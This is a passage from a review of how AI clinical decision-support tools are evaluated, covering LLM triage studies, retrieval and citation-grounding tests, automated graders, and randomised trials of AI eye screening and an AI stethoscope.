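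Given the full scenario without a user involved, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases but chose the right level of care in only 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right level of care about as often and named relevant conditions more often.

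Information was lost in both directions between people and the models. The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66–73% of the conversations, well below their score on the full text, partly because people left out symptoms. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 began with incomplete information, and the participant added more later in only seven of those. People then failed to pick out the right suggestions. The models offered an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, about a third of them correct, and the conditions people finally listed were only slightly more accurate.

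*ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (Riddle, 2026) includes Bean's account of two people given the same scenario, a life-threatening bleed around the brain. One wrote that it was the worst headache they had ever had, and the chatbot sent them to the emergency department. The other did not use those words, and the chatbot advised aspirin and staying at home. A doctor would have asked how bad the headache was and how suddenly it began.

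The trial ran in late 2024, and OpenAI told Riddle that it had since corrected some of the problems in the version tested. Confirming that would take another trial with people, because neither exam questions nor simulated patients predicted the human results well. When Bean and colleagues replaced the participants with LLMs, the simulated patients chose the right level of care 57.3% of the time, and their scores only weakly predicted how real people did on the same scenario.

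Like these participants, a community health worker with a tablet has to choose what to type in and then decide which suggestions to act on. Training should help with both, but a model's score on complete cases doesn't show by how much.

### Advice from hospital records

Gaber, Shaik and colleagues, in *Evaluating large language model workflows in clinical decision support*, took their cases from the records of 2,000 real emergency patients. They tested three Claude models from 2024 and a version of the best one, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, that could look up medical abstracts (which changed its scores by only a few points). Each model saw either the patient's details and symptoms, or these plus vital signs such as pulse and blood pressure. Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the abstracts gave these results:

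| Measure | Symptoms only | With vital signs |
|---|---|---|
| Exact triage level | 62.2% | 64.4% |
| Exact level or one level too urgent | 82.8% | 82.4% |
| At least one of three suggested specialties correct | 88.1% | 88.6% |
| At least one suggested diagnosis correct | 82.0% | 82.1% |

Even on the looser measure, which accepts mild over-triage but not under-triage, more than one patient in six was triaged incorrectly. No model was very accurate on the most urgent levels, although none confused the most critical patients with the least serious. Including vital signs did not always help. Claude 3 Haiku's score on the looser measure fell from 71.8% to 66.2% when they were included.

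The specialty score looks encouraging for referral, but its reference answers came from one of the models being tested. The records did not show which specialist a primary care doctor would have consulted, so the researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet infer this from the hospital diagnoses. Four clinicians reviewed a sample of its answers. All the models scored within about two points of each other, so any bias towards that model made little difference to the ranking, but a mistake shared by the Claude models would be marked correct.

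The score also allows three guesses, while a referral letter usually goes to one department. Scored separately, 78.9% of the suggestions matched the reference. Every patient in the records had already reached a hospital, and few had minor complaints, so the test can't show whether a model would have sent the right people there from a clinic.

### One label in the record

Researchers can also use hospital records to check AI advice against what happened to the patient. Jarrett and colleagues did this in *Outcome-grounded effect of clinically stigmatizing information on large language model emergency triage prioritization* (2026), as described in Alexander's *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first* (2026). They paired emergency patients from two US hospitals who looked equally ill on arrival, with only one in each pair later getting worse, and asked several AI models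 which patient to see first. Given neutral clinical information, the models put the patient who later got worse first well over half the time.

The researchers then added one detail to that patient's summary, testing 18 kinds of detail in 221,556 comparisons. Calling the patient a frequent visitor to the emergency department made the models stop choosing them in up to 9.4% of comparisons, and mentioning a history of psychiatric emergencies did so in up to 9.5%. The frequent-visitor label did some harm with every model and at both hospitals. Stigmatising wording always did more harm than neutral wording of the same fact, by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. Adding race, language or insurance status had no consistent harmful effect.

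These are the largest effects, and they varied a lot between models. The task was also artificial, since it compared two people and a triage nurse has to rank a full waiting room. But the reference standard is stronger than a panel's opinion, because the patient who lost priority did get worse. A referral letter can carry the same kind of label from clinic to hospital. Hospitals can run this test on their own past patients before they let a model sort the queue, as the study recommends.

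### When an AI "no" leads to a question

The harm from a wrong answer depends on what happens next. In the Brazilian system described earlier, a referral that the AI doesn't authorise goes back to the clinic with a question, so the patient stays in the system.

That makes the model's sensitivity of only 54.2% less alarming than it would be if a "no" meant rejection. Vergara and colleagues found that the model's advantage was its specificity of 80.1%, compared with 34.0% for the human gatekeepers, who authorised many referrals that lacked the necessary information. Out of 1,000 referrals, about 327 should be authorised immediately. The model would authorise 177 of these and wrongly authorise 134 others. It would request more information on the remaining 689, unnecessarily for 150 of them, so nearly four in five requests would be justified.

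The researchers suggest letting the model approve referrals on its own and having people decide the ones it does not approve. The model could approve about 22,000 of the state's 72,000 monthly referrals. By the figures above, more than four in ten of those approvals would be premature, but the harm would be an unnecessary appointment, and the human gatekeepers made this mistake more often.

A question about a referral is harmless only if somebody answers it quickly. The model's sensitivity ranged from 71.8% in rheumatology to 36.9% in proctology, where a delay could matter to a patient with bowel cancer. Raising the threshold for approval from 50% to 80% would increase specificity to 97.1% but reduce sensitivity to 19.4%, so most patients who were ready for a specialist would have to wait for another exchange. The researchers chose a small neural network that reads the referral text because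 it could run on modest public computers. They did not test LLMs, and were still designing a live trial when they published.

### A chatbot that follows flowcharts

The chatbots in these studies could give any advice. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-agent self-triage system with medical flowcharts*, built a chatbot at the University of California San Diego that must follow a published procedure. It uses 100 flowcharts from the American Medical Association, each a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in advice such as self-care or emergency treatment. One part of the system uses the patient's age, sex and first sentence to choose a chart. Another interprets each reply and decides whether to move to the next question, and a third puts the questions into plain language. Becker's Hospital Review reports that the study appeared in *Nature Health* in April 2026 and that clinicians would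 be able to review the conversations and intervene.

The system chose the right chart for 84.7% of 2,000 simulated opening sentences. Once it had a chart, it handled 99.1% of 37,200 simulated replies acceptably, which includes asking again when a reply was unclear. If a conversation has six questions and errors are independent, about 80% of conversations would have no errors, and the system would have chosen the wrong chart in three-quarters of the rest.

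A common cause of wrong chart choices was a patient mentioning two related symptoms, such as chest pain and shortness of breath. The charts for both symptoms might direct the patient to the emergency department, so a wrong chart does not necessarily lead to wrong advice. The correct chart was among the three closest matches 95.3% of the time, and the researchers expect a finished product to show patients these alternatives. Choosing the chart is the weakest step, and a nurse could quickly confirm the choice before the questions begin. A free-form model has no comparable step to check, because nobody can see where a wrong answer began.

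Four LLMs simulated the patients, and the system chose the right chart for 90.6% of the sentences written by one LLM and 79.6% of those written by another. Real people may differ more, as Bean and colleagues found. Liu and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, so a newer model might choose charts more accurately. They measured whether the system followed the charts but did not have doctors judge whether the final advice was right.

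Rule-based tools can also give wrong triage advice. In *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage*, the NHS's rule-based symptom checker recommended a call with a nurse for acute angle-closure glaucoma, which can quickly destroy sight. ChatGPT and Gemini both recommended the emergency department for that case, but both over-triaged a kidney infection that the NHS checker classified correctly. The test included only five emergencies, so it doesn't show which approach is safer, but a clinic that adopts flowcharts still needs someone to check them for errors.

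### Missed illness and extra alarms

Ashour and El-Banna (2026) combined results on all kinds of AI triage, including older prediction models and language models. Four studies of adult emergency patients gave a pooled AUC of 0.874, so the models would rank a patient who became critically ill above one who did not about 87% of the time.

An AUC doesn't show how many patients a hospital would miss, because that depends on the score at which staff act. Ashour and El-Banna therefore modelled outcomes under assumed thresholds and rates of illness. For every 10,000 visits, AI-assisted triage might miss 12 to 38 fewer critically ill patients and escalate 45 to 120 more patients who were not critically ill. These ranges allow for anywhere from about one to ten extra false alarms for each additional critically ill patient caught.

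Many hospitals would accept even ten, if they had the staff to see the extra patients. But nobody observed these numbers in a hospital. According to the paper, the evidence doesn't establish that AI is better than conventional triage at the thresholds hospitals would use, or that it improves patients' outcomes. Community clinics, where critical illness is rarer, should also expect more false alarms for each case caught.

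### What the written case leaves out

A written case can include findings that clinic staff would have to obtain themselves. If a vignette says that Mrs Banda's right eye has fragile new vessels, the model only has to classify them as urgent. In the clinic, a nurse has to take a clear photograph and someone has to notice the vessels. Missing findings also affect the advice. For patients who could have stayed at home, ChatGPT Health over-triaged in 95.3% of responses when the case gave only symptoms, compared with 34.4% when it included findings. Clinics without a laboratory will mostly be working with cases that give only symptoms.

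The writer of a case also decides what information the model gets, and in most of these tests the model can't ask for more. Fraile Navarro and colleagues found that 60% of free replies gave advice that depended on information missing from the case, and 37% included a question for the patient. They propose writing the patient's answers in advance, so that researchers can give every model the same facts and score its advice at the end of a conversation. This would show whether a model asks about the severity of a headache, but it would still leave out patients who don't know the answer or have no glucose meter at home.

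Finally, these tests don't measure what happens after the model answers. Wrongly telling an asthma patient to see a doctor within 24–48 hours counts as the same error whether the patient lives beside a hospital or relies on a clinic that next opens in three days, but only the first patient can easily go to the hospital if their breathing gets worse. A clinician might also overrule the advice, and measuring that takes a different kind of experiment. The tests also leave out the wasted trips and appointments, described earlier, that over-triage causes in practice.

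## Tests of whether recommendations rest on their cited evidence

Tests on written cases score a model's advice but mostly not its reasons. But a nurse who doubts the advice will look at the reasons first, especially any guideline the model cites. If the guideline doesn't support the advice, she may reject a correct referral, or accept a wrong one because it comes with a citation.

### How retrieval produces a recommendation

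Mrs Phiri, another invented patient, is 34 weeks pregnant. At a routine visit, a community clinic nurse measures her blood pressure at 168/112. Many guidelines class blood pressure in pregnancy as severe if the first number is at least 160 or the second is at least 110. Pressure that high can cause a stroke and may be a sign of pre-eclampsia, a pregnancy disorder that can lead to seizures. The clinic's LLM adviser recommends sending her to hospital today and cites the national guideline's threshold for severe high blood pressure.

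*Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025) describes how an adviser that uses retrieval-augmented generation produces an answer. Beforehand, somebody chooses the documents, and software splits them into passages and converts each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When a nurse asks a question, the software does the same to the question and ranks the passages by how closely they match it. It then gives the model the question and the top few passages, and the model writes an answer with citations.

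Any of these steps can go wrong. The clinic may have loaded an old edition of the guideline. If the nurse's question doesn't mention the pregnancy, the search may return guidance for adults who aren't pregnant, which often reserves emergency action for readings above 180/120. The search may rank the right passage twentieth when the model receives only the top sixteen. The software may have split the guideline between the threshold and the sentence about what to do, so that the model receives only the threshold. Even with the right passage, the model may misread or ignore it. Because the model writes the citation the same way it writes the rest of its answer, the passage it cites may not be the one that led to the advice.

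Kim and colleagues had 18 medical experts check each stage for 200 questions, half from real patients and half in the style of the US medical licensing exam. The search covered research abstracts, guidelines, textbooks and Wikipedia. Only 22% of the top 16 passages for each question were relevant on average, and 31% of the questions had no relevant passages among their 16. GPT-4o cited an average of 1.8 relevant and 2.6 irrelevant passages per answer, and used about half of the relevant passages it received.

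Retrieval made the answers slightly worse. The share of answers without a factual error fell from 68% to 62% for GPT-4o and from 39.5% to 38.5% for Llama 3.1, a much smaller model. The experts agreed only moderately on what counted as an error, so the size of the loss is uncertain, but there was clearly no gain. When the researchers filtered out irrelevant passages and rewrote the search question, retrieval helped on harder exam questions, by up to 12 percentage points for Llama and 6.6 for GPT-4o. Both models date from 2024. Newer ones may be better at ignoring irrelevant passages, but they still can't use passages that the search didn't find.

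### A triage study in which retrieval helped

Retrieval did much better in a Hong Kong emergency department. *Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage* (Wong, 2026) tested DeepSeek-V3 on the triage notes of 236 real patients. Senior nurses who couldn't see the original decisions set the reference answers on a five-level scale. The model received either the note alone or the note plus sections of the Hong Kong triage guideline and similar cases from a database of 3,000 past visits.

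With retrieval, the model's accuracy rose from 54.2% to 80.2%. When the study grouped the five levels into immediate, urgent and non-urgent, over-triage fell from 68 patients to 30. Under-triage hardly changed, from four patients to three, but the published figures imply that the errors differed. Without retrieval, the model classed four urgent patients as non-urgent, which at that hospital means a wait of about four hours instead of half an hour. With retrieval, it classed three of the 46 immediate patients as urgent, so they would have waited about half an hour instead of being seen at once. Three patients are too few to show that retrieval makes a model worse at recognising emergencies, and the model with retrieval still classed all 13 patients whose illness proved life-threatening as immediate. A hospital should nevertheless check the results for immediate patients separately, because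 overall accuracy does not show how many of them were under-triaged.

The two studies probably differ because a general model has already learned most of what a medical exam covers, but not how one city's hospitals separate "urgent" from "semi-urgent". On exam questions, a poor search therefore mainly adds distraction. In Gaber and colleagues' test, looking up medical abstracts changed triage scores by only a few points, which fits this explanation. Retrieval is therefore likely to help clinics most with local matters, such as the national referral threshold or which hospital has a maternity unit.

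In Hong Kong, the past cases alone also helped more than the guideline alone. That makes the system harder to check, because a nurse can compare advice with a published rule more easily than with a handful of past cases. Nobody had reviewed the triage levels in the database, so the model could have copied the staff's mistakes.

### Five questions about one referral

Calling a recommendation "evidence-grounded" can mean several things. *When fluency outpaces provenance* separates three questions: whether the source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it suits the user's situation. A referral raises two more questions, because it also depends on facts about the patient and on an inference from the evidence to an action.

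One test is whether the cited source exists. In Mrs Phiri's case it does, and the nurse can open the guideline. Software can check this quickly when sources have standard identifiers. *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) describes an automatic check of 1,147 identifiers from PubMed, the main database of medical papers, that took under ten seconds per lookup. Retrieval reduces invented references but doesn't eliminate them, because a model can still add some from memory. Kim and colleagues' figures imply that about 1% of GPT-4o's references and 29% of Llama's could not be found.

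The cited passage supports only part of the claim. It defines severe hypertension, which supports calling 168/112 severe, but it doesn't support "today". The adviser should also have cited the part of the guideline that sets out what to do about severe hypertension, because the nurse needs it to check the timing.

The third check is whether the cited passage is current and valid for this country and level of care. A passage could pass the first two checks but come from an edition that the health ministry has since replaced, or from a hospital guideline that tells staff to start a drip and monitor the baby, which a community clinic can't do.

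One test is whether the patient's record supports the facts behind the advice, in this case a current pregnancy and a blood pressure reading of 168/112 taken today. The record may still list a pregnancy that ended last year. The model may have used a reading from an earlier visit, or left out a second reading that was much lower.

*Does the recommendation follow?* If the guideline calls for hospital care on the same day, the referral follows from the threshold and the reading. But if Mrs Phiri also had a severe headache and blurred vision, "today" might be too slow, and she might need an ambulance now. If the guideline calls for a dose of medicine before the journey, advice that mentions only the journey is incomplete. Checking the citation and the reading would not reveal either problem.

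Mrs Phiri's referral could pass all five checks and still be wrong. If the nurse used a cuff too small for her arm, the reading is too high, and her true pressure might be 150/96. She would still need care, but perhaps not hospital admission tonight. No citation check can find this error, because the record does contain 168/112. MedRLM's evidence graph would trace the advice back to the reading but not to the cuff. A cuff that is too large is more dangerous, because it makes the reading too low. A woman with severe hypertension could then be sent home and told to return next week, even though the recommendation cites her record accurately. To catch either error, someone with the patient has to check the cuff and measure again.

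### Checking citations claim by claim

Most research on citations deals with the second question. Ji, Kwak and colleagues (2026) point out in *MedRAGChecker* that one unsupported sentence in a mostly sound answer can affect safety. Researchers therefore split answers into claims and compare each one with its source.

SourceCheckup, published in 2025, tested whether the web pages that LLMs cited in answers to medical questions supported those answers. *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that SourceCheckup found at least half of the responses were not fully supported. *VERICITE* (Ma, Chu and Fuhr, 2026) tested four LLMs that retrieved PubMed abstracts and cited them sentence by sentence. Zhang and colleagues report that only a minority of those LLMs' cited claims followed from their sources.

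Zhang and colleagues set a stricter task. They asked 14 models 222 questions about heart disease and diabetes, gave them sections from four US guidelines, and required a word-for-word quote for every claim. A program checked that each quote was in the guideline, and an LLM judged whether the quote alone supported everything in the claim. The last column of the table also counts claims as supported if a second search found the missing support in the sections the model was given.

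| Model | Claims with a genuine quote | Claims the quote fully supports | Including support found by a second search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 99.1% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 73.5% | 92.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 36.3% | 13.2% | 29.3% |

Claude Opus 5 quoted accurately but too little. In one answer about a pregnant woman, it recommended low-dose aspirin from 12 weeks to reduce her risk of pre-eclampsia, with a quote that gave the dose and the purpose but not the starting week. A nurse would have to open the guideline to confirm when to start, which is the work the quote was supposed to save her. Still, the second search found support for most such claims, so the model had usually left evidence out rather than made something up. (The second search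 skipped claims without a genuine quote, so the last column is probably too harsh on the two small models at the bottom.)

Across all 14 models, only two of about 7,000 quoted claims contradicted their quotes. In about 300 others, the model overstated the strength of a recommendation. In a referral, this could turn a guideline's "consider referral" into "refer", and a nurse who only glanced at the quote might not notice.

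The same models will probably score lower in clinics. An LLM wrote the questions from the guidelines, so the guidelines always contained the answer, and Zhang and colleagues call this close to a best case. Most models improved when the prompt explicitly asked for quotes covering every point, so a supplier can fix part of the problem by changing the prompt.

### When old and new guidance conflict

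A recommendation that accurately quotes a withdrawn guideline is still bad advice. In *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (2026), Zeng, Zhan and colleagues tested how models handle two conflicting sources when one has clearly replaced the other. They collected 1,709 changes between successive editions of clinical guidelines, gave 14 models the old recommendation together with evidence from the new edition, and examined the recommendation each model wrote.

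GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model tested, detected the change in 98.0% of cases, gave a clinically correct recommendation in 91.6%, and included the whole change in its recommendation in 77.9%. Qwen3-4B, which is small enough to run on a clinic's own computer, scored 90.8%, 80.2% and 58.5% on the same measures. When a new recommendation replaced an old one outright, Qwen3-4B detected the change in 94.5% of cases but fully applied the new recommendation in only 41.1%.

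The gap between noticing a change and fully applying it overstates the danger, because some of the incomplete answers left out only minor details. But when two clinicians reviewed 300 of Qwen3-4B's answers, from a sample chosen to include more failures than usual, they judged 61 of the 144 incomplete ones clinically wrong.

Qwen3-4B kept outdated content in 3.0% of cases where a guideline's new edition added a recommendation, but in about 10% of cases where the edition changed a recommendation's strength or the patients it applied to. Extending same-day referral in a maternity guideline to women with slightly lower readings would be a change of the second kind. Telling the model to prioritize the new text reduced outdated content from 5.9% to 4.3% overall, but did not significantly increase the share of changes it fully applied. Deleting the old edition from the database would be more reliable,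 although the model may still reproduce content from it that it learned in training.

Models also have trouble applying guidance during a conversation. *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* (2026) used 32,155 recommendations from several countries. Depending on the model, 21.8% to 63.2% of responses followed the relevant recommendation, though the models could identify it much more often.

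A conflict is harder to resolve when the two guidelines that disagree are both current, for example a national one and an international one. An instruction to prefer the newer text could then lead the adviser to choose the wrong one. The clinic has to decide in advance which authority it follows, and the adviser should show the nurse the disagreement.

### Facts from the patient's record

None of these citation tests shows whether a model gets the patient's own facts right. *From Attribution to Abstention* (2026) describes a summary that Qwen3-8B, another small model, wrote of a consultation about a skin condition. The summary included polycystic ovary syndrome, a hormonal disorder, as an explanation, although nobody had mentioned it. The explanation was plausible, and a doctor who believed it might have ordered unnecessary hormone tests.

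One remedy is to stop the model from rewording the record. The system in *KR Labs at ArchEHR-QA 2025* (Kovács, Schmitt and Recski, 2025) selects relevant sentences from a patient's notes and copies them word for word into an answer template. This prevents invented findings, and it would also have prevented the error described earlier, in which a summary changed a "moderate" heart valve problem to a "severe" one. The system can still select the wrong sentence, such as an outdated blood pressure reading from a long record that contains twenty, or miss a relevant sentence, which the nurse then never sees.

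An answer can also match the record by luck. *The Hallucination Dependence Index* (Gonehal, Wen and Novey) points out that two models can both have 87% of their claims supported even though one uses the evidence and the other relies on what is usually true of such patients. It therefore compares a model's output with and without the evidence, keeping the rest of the prompt identical. *RAG-X* (Sivakumar, Sugumaran and Qiang, 2026) scores the search and the answer separately, to distinguish grounded answers from ones that are right by chance. A clinic could run a simple version of the with-and-without comparison by changing Mrs Phiri's blood pressure reading to 118/76 and asking again. If the adviser still recommends sending her to hospital today for severe hypertension, it isn't using the reading in her record.

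### How far to trust automated graders

Most of these results depend on a program that decides whether a source supports a claim, because medical experts' labels are expensive, as *MedCite* (2025) notes. The grader is usually another LLM with strict instructions. In *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026), for example, it must use only the passages supplied, ignore outside medical knowledge and the journal's reputation, and decide whether each passage supports the complete claim, conflicts with it or is insufficient.

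Researchers validate an LLM grader by comparing its labels with people's. In Zhang and colleagues' study, two team members labelled 70 claims without seeing the grader's decisions. Their agreement with each other (kappa 0.85) was similar to their agreement with the grader (0.86 and 0.81). This is good evidence that the grader works for that task, but the sample was small and both labellers co-wrote the paper. When the researchers tried two other LLMs as graders, their agreement with the original grader was lower, at 0.79 and 0.65.

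Percentage agreement can make a grader look better than it is. Zeng and colleagues had a second LLM regrade Qwen3-4B's answers, and the two graders agreed 94.5% of the time on whether the model had recognised the change. But the model had recognised it in nearly all its answers, so the graders would have agreed about 87% of the time by chance, and kappa was only 0.57. A clinic validating a grader should include plenty of claims that the source doesn't support, since those are what the grader needs to catch.

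Results also depend on whether the grader is asked about support or contradiction. *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* had an LLM check 200 claims from its own rare-disease system and found that 1.0% of the cited abstracts contradicted the claim. This low rate is weak evidence that the abstracts support the claims, because an irrelevant source, such as a cataract guideline cited for blood pressure advice, wouldn't contradict the claim either. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* reports that graders also give too much credit to a second document from a trial they have already seen, even when they recognise the connection. Two papers from the same trial may therefore make the evidence for a referral look stronger than it is.

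LLM graders may also favour writing like their own. In Zeng and colleagues' study, the main grader was an OpenAI model and OpenAI's models scored highest. Zhang and colleagues used one of the models under test as their grader, but found no evidence of favouritism when they checked with two other graders. Even an unbiased grader can't detect whether a guideline has expired or applies in another country if it is given only a claim and a quote.

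### Whether citations raise trust more than accuracy

The case for retrieval is that clinics can update and check it. A health ministry that changes its referral threshold can replace one document without retraining the model. The Hong Kong study shows that local documents can make advice much more accurate. In Zhang and colleagues' test, a reader could usually trace the better models' claims to the guideline.

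Critics object that readers treat a citation as proof. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* partly supports this objection. It cites a randomised study in which clinicians trusted AI recommendations substantially more when each claim was linked to a guideline than when they saw more traditional explanations, though the paper presents this as an advantage. Primary care doctors interviewed for *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care* said that checking an LLM's references gave them a sense of security. Some described looking at which sources the model had used and how reliable they were. Checking this is sensible, but a reliable source may still not support the claim beside it.

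Kim and colleagues found that a citation's relevance can be a weak guide to a statement's accuracy. GPT-4o's statements were correct 97.1% of the time when it cited a relevant passage and 95.2% of the time when it cited an irrelevant one. A nurse who rejected every statement with an irrelevant citation would therefore mostly reject correct ones. For Llama, the figures were 93.8% and 85.5%, so an irrelevant citation is a more useful warning with a weaker model.

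The objection is strongest against a bare list of references. *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* estimates that checking one ordinary reference by hand takes two to five minutes. GPT-4o gave about five references per answer, so a full check would take 10 to 25 minutes, and few nurses have that long for one patient. A short quote beside each claim takes seconds to read, so the nurse has a realistic chance of noticing that the quoted evidence supports "severe" but not "today".

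## Randomised trials in working clinics

The benefit of AI decision support depends partly on whether the nurse has time to read the quote beside each claim and whether the patient goes to the hospital when referred. Randomised trials can show what AI changes in a working clinic because the groups should be alike on average, so a later difference between them probably comes from the new arrangement. That arrangement usually includes more than software. For example, patients may also get a faster result, extra counselling or a phone call. A trial measures the combined effect of these changes unless its design separates them.

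### A same-day result in Tanzania

The Tanzanian programme that chose SELENA+ because it works offline then tested it in a randomised trial, described in *Artificial intelligence-supported diabetic retinopathy screening in Tanzania* (Cleland, Bascaran and colleagues, 2024). Staff photographed every patient's eyes through dilated pupils. In the AI group, the software graded the photographs on the spot, and a member of the screening team explained the result face to face. In the other group, a doctor training in ophthalmology graded the photographs later, and staff phoned the patient, typically after two to four weeks. Both groups heard the same counselling script, which covered what retinopathy is, how referral works and why treatment is worthwhile.

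The trial included 2,378 people at 24 hospitals. Among those with referable retinopathy, 35.9% of the AI group attended a specialist clinic within eight weeks, compared with 18.2% of the group without AI, according to the International Centre for Eye Health's *Artificial Intelligence for DR detection in LMICs*. Those who attended took an average of 10.9 days to do so with AI and 36.9 days without it.

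Experienced English graders decided who truly had referable disease. The protocol measures attendance among all of these people, including anyone whose disease the software or the trainee missed. Those people had no reason to attend and would count as non-attenders. The result therefore combines detection and attendance, the first two steps of the referral chain. Some of the gain could come from finding more disease, though the centre attributes it to patients getting their results immediately and in person.

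The eight-week limit probably favours the AI group. Patients who waited two to four weeks for a phone call had only four to six weeks left to attend. Those who attended took more than five weeks on average, so others may well have come after the eight weeks ended. The gap in eventual attendance could therefore be smaller than 18 percentage points.

Before the trial, 42% of the people the same programme referred with potentially sight-threatening disease had attended. That figure is not directly comparable with the trial's because it leaves out anyone whose disease the programme missed. A before-and-after comparison would have suggested that AI made attendance worse, but the trial avoided this problem by having its own control group.

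Nearly two-thirds of the people with referable disease in the AI group hadn't reached the clinic after eight weeks. Cleland and colleagues did not design the trial to be large enough to detect a change in treatment or eyesight. The Tanzanian health ministry, which collaborated on the study, has committed to using AI in diabetic eye screening in several regions.

### How much a faster result achieves

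The Tanzanian AI group had a different grader, a faster result and a conversation in person, so the trial can't separate the effects of these three differences. An earlier trial in Rwanda isolated the effect of a faster result. According to *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management of Diabetic Retinopathy*, software graded the photographs of all 827 people screened and flagged 275 for referral, and the researchers randomised only those 275. One group got their results immediately and received a colour-coded report. The other got theirs by text message and phone three to five days later, after a person had graded the photographs.

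*Referral uptake after diabetic retinopathy screening with artificial intelligence-assisted care pathways* (Leigh, Sherrington and colleagues, 2026) reports that 51.5% of people attended their referral when they got their screening results immediately, compared with 39.6% when results were delayed. The software had flagged everyone in both groups, so its accuracy can't explain the difference. The odds ratio, which compares the odds of attending in the two groups and is 1 when there is no difference, was 1.62, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.00 to 2.61. The true gain in attendance could plausibly be anywhere from close to zero to about twice the 12 percentage points observed.

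Even so, a gain of 12 points is large compared with what better software could achieve. In the worked example of the referral chain, 220 of 500 people with the disease reached treatment at the Rwandan attendance rate of 51.5%. At 39.6%, only 169 would have. Immediate results therefore bring about 51 more people to treatment in that example, while a perfect classifier would add only 25.

### Six studies and a misleading average

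Leigh and colleagues combined the Rwandan trial with five other studies and estimated that referred patients were 1.89 times as likely to attend after AI screening as after the usual pathway (confidence interval 1.18 to 3.03). The Tanzanian results came too late to be included. The last column of the table shows attendance with AI divided by attendance without it.

| Study | Design | Usual pathway | Attended with AI | Attended without AI | Ratio |
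|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rwanda | Randomised | Result after 3–5 days | 51.5% | 39.6% | 1.3 |
| China | One period after the other | Human grading | 77.8% | 58.4% | 1.3 |
| Thailand | Alternating weeks | Human grading | 89.1% | 70.9% | 1.3 |
| US, young people | Randomised | Referral of everyone | 64.0% | 21.7% | 3.0 |
| US, primary care | Past patients as controls | Referral of everyone | 55.4% | 18.7% | 3.0 |
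| US, remote grading | Before and after | Human grading | 35.5% | 12.0% | 3.0 |

None of the six studies had a ratio near the average of 1.89. Attendance roughly tripled in the three American studies and rose by about a third in the other three, so the average is a poor forecast for any particular clinic.

Two of the American studies compared different kinds of patients, because the usual pathway referred everyone with diabetes for an eye examination and the AI pathway referred only those with a positive result. Patients who have just been told that a photograph shows disease have a stronger reason to attend than those due for a routine check. In the trial with young people, 16 of 25 referred patients attended after AI screening, compared with 18 of 83 under the usual pathway. This is good evidence for screening patients before referring them, but a human grader giving immediate results might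 have achieved much the same.

The pathways differed in other ways too. The Thai programme sent text reminders to patients in the AI group, the American primary care clinic phoned them to arrange appointments, and the Chinese programme gave them a report with treatment advice. The American study of remote grading counted only appointments at one university's eye institute, so patients who went elsewhere are counted as non-attenders. The review also gives two figures for Thai attendance without AI, 70.9% and 77.3%. With the higher figure, chance could explain the difference. Leigh and colleagues rate the certainty of the overall evidence as low and attribute the gains as much to redesigned pathways as to the software.

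Attendance rose by 23.9 percentage points among patients who were referred, which is one extra attendance for every 4.2 referrals. The review incorrectly describes this as one more completed referral for about every four patients screened with AI. If a programme refers a tenth of the people it screens, it has to screen about 42 to gain one attendance, so a manager who budgeted on one in four would overestimate the benefit tenfold.

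### An AI stethoscope that few doctors kept using

*Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope (TRICORDER)* (Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues, 2026) reports a UK trial of a stethoscope that records 15 seconds of heart sounds and electrical activity. Three programs then check the recording for signs of a weakly pumping heart, atrial fibrillation and heart valve disease. The researchers randomised whole general practices, giving 96 of them the stethoscopes and training and leaving 109 with usual care. The protocol let doctors decide when to use the device, whereas eye screening programmes photograph everyone who comes, so the software gets used.

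Over 12 months, practices with the device diagnosed new heart failure at 0.94 times the rate of the others, with a confidence interval of 0.86 to 1.02, so an increase of more than about 2% is unlikely. Hinze's *Use of AI-enabled stethoscopes in primary care examined* reports that diagnoses of atrial fibrillation and valve disease didn't rise significantly either. The trial also found no shift from diagnosis in hospital to diagnosis in the community, where doctors can start treatment before an emergency.

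Clinicians rarely used the AI stethoscope. The 972 who tried it recorded 12,725 examinations, about 13 each, in practices with more than 700,000 registered patients. The British Heart Foundation's *AI stethoscope can detect three heart conditions in 15 seconds* reports that after a year, 70% of the practices had stopped using it or used it infrequently. In Medcalf's *AI-enabled stethoscopes show promise for improving diagnosis of cardiovascular conditions*, one of the researchers explains that the stethoscope added steps to a consultation and did not connect well with the practices' record systems.

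The British Heart Foundation's article, however, based on results presented at a conference in August 2025, reported that patients examined with the stethoscope were 2.33 times as likely to be diagnosed with heart failure. This figure comes from a per-protocol analysis, which counts only patients who received the intervention. The 0.94 figure comes from an intention-to-treat analysis, which compares everyone in the groups as randomised, whether or not their doctor used the device.

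Randomisation protects only the intention-to-treat comparison. Doctors chose whom to examine, and presumably chose patients whose hearts they were worried about. The researchers matched these patients with similar ones from the control practices, but only on what the records contained. StatsChat's *Waiting for the details* (2026), by the biostatistician Thomas Lumley, adds that this analysis covered only about half of the patients examined, because the researchers couldn't link the rest to their records.

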